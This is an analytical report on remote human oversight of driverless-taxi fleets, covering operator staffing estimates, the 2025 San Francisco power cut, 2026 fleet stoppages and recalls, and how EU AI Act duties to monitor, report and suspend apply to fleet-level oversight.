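All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. The staffing problem is still easy to see with assumed figures. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles, each vehicle asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes one minute:

1,000 ÷ 2 = 500 requests an hour

500 minutes of work ÷ 60 = 8.3 people

About eight people are busy at any time. If all 1,000 vehicles need help within the same ten minutes, for example because of a power cut, the company needs 1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 people to keep up. The average load is almost useless for predicting this peak, because it is calculated as if vehicles needed help independently of each other.

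Researchers on human–robot interaction call the number of robots one person can handle the "fan-out". A simple way to estimate it is to divide the time between a robot's requests by the time each request takes. In this example, the result is 120 vehicles per person, but that person would have no spare time.

People perform worse well before that point. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Their performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly when they had 16 missiles. The researchers suggested that performance declines once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time.

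The limit is much lower if the person has to do more of the work. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005), 36 licensed pilots flew one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. Sound alerts or an autopilot improved their performance by relieving them of part of the job. Neither experiment involved robotaxis, so the numbers do not apply directly to them, but the effect of workload probably does.

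With the 70% limit, the company with 1,000 vehicles needs 8.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 12 people on duty. If all the vehicles send requests at once, those 12 people take 83 minutes to answer them all.

Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. That is far more than the 16 missiles, but Waymo's staff answer individual requests from a shared queue and are not each responsible for 43 cars. This level of staffing could be ample on an ordinary day but far too low in a power cut.

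A company can prepare for surges by keeping staff in reserve, reducing how often vehicles request help, or running fewer vehicles. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Suppose bad weather causes each vehicle to send a help request every 20 minutes instead of every two hours. Twelve people who are busy 70% of the time can then support only 168 vehicles, so the other 832 should park before the queue builds up.

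### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars may also request confirmation from staff before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion.

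According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA)'s account of a hearing that city supervisors held on 2 March 2026, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 instances, and the city's emergency crews removed at least two of the cars. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

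The SFCTA reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. City officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so the SFCTA figure probably counts some cars several times (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

The overload also slowed the hotline that emergency crews use to reach the people who can move Waymo's cars, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond. A patient in an ambulance stuck behind a stopped car depends on that remote help, even if companies can reasonably claim that the car's own passengers are safe without it.

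Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving the whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment and had not yet adapted them to a larger fleet. The update reduced human involvement in individual decisions. That is an improvement if the cars rarely misjudge a dark junction, which Waymo should be able to check from its records of thousands of crossings.

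Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote system treats every car as independent. A stop that is a safe state for one car can therefore be unsafe when hundreds of cars stop.

California has since tightened its rules. Companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also mark an emergency zone electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. But directing the cars to leave will not clear the street if they are already stuck. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2025), the engineers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain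 size to ensure that operators can handle large-scale failures.

### Fleet-wide stops in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, Reuters (2026) reported. Police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and suspected a system failure. They reported no injuries, but one passenger needed half an hour to reach customer support, according to ForkLog (2026).

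A shortage of people had held up cars in San Francisco that mostly still worked. A shared technical fault seems more likely in Wuhan, so extra remote staff might not have been able to restart the cars. Within four weeks the authorities had suspended both new permits for autonomous vehicles and Baidu's service in Wuhan, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

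Waymo cars idling in gridlock in San Francisco also ran out of battery during the Independence Day holiday and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A battery drains slowly, so staff with an overview of the fleet should be able to anticipate this kind of problem.

In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused service across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing early is much safer because the cars can still drive to a depot.

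### From the first event to a fix

A 2026 recall shows how long it can take to correct a fault across a fleet. Some Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on motorways because they failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. The dates come mainly from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and from The Washington Times (2026).

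| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes ramp closure signs and enters a construction zone in Phoenix | 0 |
| 19 April | The same thing happens five more times | 8 |
| 20 April | Waymo's safety committee begins its review | 9 |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area | 37 |
| By 22 May | Waymo pauses its motorway service | 41 |
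| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall | 58 |
| 12 June | Waymo reports the recall, which covers 3,871 units | 62 |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to update the software | 66 |

The review began one day after the cluster in Phoenix, so Waymo recognised a possible pattern quickly. But it did not withdraw the whole fleet from motorways until another month had passed and seven more cars had been involved.

The update did not solve the problem. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from motorways in the state because its cars kept entering construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In one of the new incidents, three cars entered a closure near Burlingame. Waymo then stopped motorway trips in its other markets. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the restriction will stay until the company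 corrects the faults.

An earlier fault took less time to correct. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event while monitoring its cars in service, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, so a replacement came 44 days after the event.

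Limits can change much faster than software. When an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded road on 20 April 2026, the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and all affected vehicles had these changes the same day (NHTSA, 2026). The permanent remedy was still in development. Temporary limits can also be too loose, as they were during the November floods, so somebody has to keep revising them until the permanent remedy works.

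### Duties to monitor, report and suspend

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. Much of the data comes from deployers, who must, under Article 26, monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk.

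Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report sooner if it has already established a link between the system and the harm.

An event counts as a serious incident only if it causes actual harm. If a high-risk machine drove into a closed area without hitting anybody, Article 73 would not require a report, although an analyst should notice six such events in nine days. Detecting near misses therefore depends on the provider's monitoring under Article 72 and on deployers reporting them.

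If a provider has reason to think that its system does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Authorities can order similar measures under Article 79. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system in use, so a remote command that disables a system can count as a recall.

These duties do not apply equally to the three product groups. For medical devices, device law governs injury reports, and Article 73 adds only reports of breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. Article 26 will not apply to machinery, so a factory may have no specific duty to tell a robot's maker when the robot stops too late. Without that duty, the maker's analysts would have too little data.

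The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles has its own in-service reporting system. Manufacturers have one month to report certain safety problems that need a remedy, and they submit wider reports every year. A month is soon enough for finding patterns, but an authority would need to hear much sooner to stop a dangerous manoeuvre from happening again.

### Can fleet oversight satisfy Article 14?

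Oversight of a whole fleet can arguably satisfy Article 14. Article 14(1) requires effective oversight while a system is in use, and analysts monitor the fleet throughout its service life. They can detect anomalies, as Article 14(4)(a) requires, and the power to suspend every unit fits the stop function in Article 14(4)(e). Article 14(3) also lets providers build oversight measures into the system, which could include the data link and the command to suspend.

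Fleet data also reveals rare faults far better than a single overseer can. Waymo reported that its cars drive more than four million miles (about 6.4 million kilometres) a week. A fault that occurs once every million kilometres would appear about six times a week across the fleet. Someone watching only one of its 3,000 cars would wait about nine years to see it once.

The argument is weakest on point (d), the power to override an output "in any particular situation", because the review comes after the fact. Baum and Laux count a periodic review as synchronous correction only if it happens before the output takes effect. A hospital could hold X-ray reports for an evening and check them in a batch, but an emergency stop cannot be delayed for review.

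Fleet oversight comes too late for the first person a fault injures. Supporters can argue that when harm takes less than a second, a person on the spot would also be too late, so the first victim needs better design or a second automatic layer. That argument doesn't apply to slower hazards, such as an insulin pump acting on a false sensor reading, where an alert user could have intervened.

The objection also understates how much harm a slow response allows after the first injury. Suppose a fleet drives 6 million kilometres a week and a fault injures one person every 12 million kilometres. If the company keeps operating and takes 66 days to fix the fault, as in the construction-zone recall, the fault injures nearly five more people on average. If it suspends the function within a day, the expected number is 0.07. Providers who rely on fleet oversight should therefore be able to suspend a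 function before they understand what is wrong with it.

Under Article 26, the deployer assigns people to oversee the system, but the provider often holds the fleet data. A robotaxi company that develops and runs its own cars can both oversee them and monitor the fleet data. A hospital that buys an AI device cannot see what happened with it in other hospitals, and the manufacturer does not know about conditions at that hospital, such as a shortage of radiologists on a particular night.

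Baum and Laux place the deployer's cycle of configuring, using and inspecting a system within the longer period in which the provider is responsible for it, so both can correct the system. The provider's analysts can warn every hospital about a fault, and each hospital's overseer can switch the device off locally. But Griesel and Matschak found it unclear whether deployers may outsource oversight, so a hospital that left all oversight to the provider would take a legal risk. When a patient uses a device at home, there is no deployer, and the provider may be the only organisation able to oversee it.

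Every unit in the fleet receives updates through the same channel, so a mistaken update can affect them all, and a hacker who gained control of the update system could do the same damage deliberately. The companies that answered Markey described encryption and strict access controls, and Aurora's trucks do not accept remote steering or braking. The vehicle's own check also helps against bad advice, but it is a poor defence against a bad update, because the update may change the check.

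Providers can limit the damage from a faulty update by updating a few units first. This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If Waymo updated 1% of its fleet, those 30 cars would drive about 64,000 kilometres a week and take about 16 weeks, on average, to encounter a fault that occurs once in a million kilometres. Waiting that long would also delay updates that prevent injuries.

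Commands that only tighten a limit usually carry less risk than updates that change how a system behaves, so they can go to all units faster. An order to stop is an exception, because hundreds of cars stopping in their lanes at once can block ambulances and fire engines. The standard command should therefore make cars finish or shorten their trips and park out of the way. The provider should reserve an immediate stop for faults that make driving on more dangerous than stopping, and should require a second person to confirm it when there is time.
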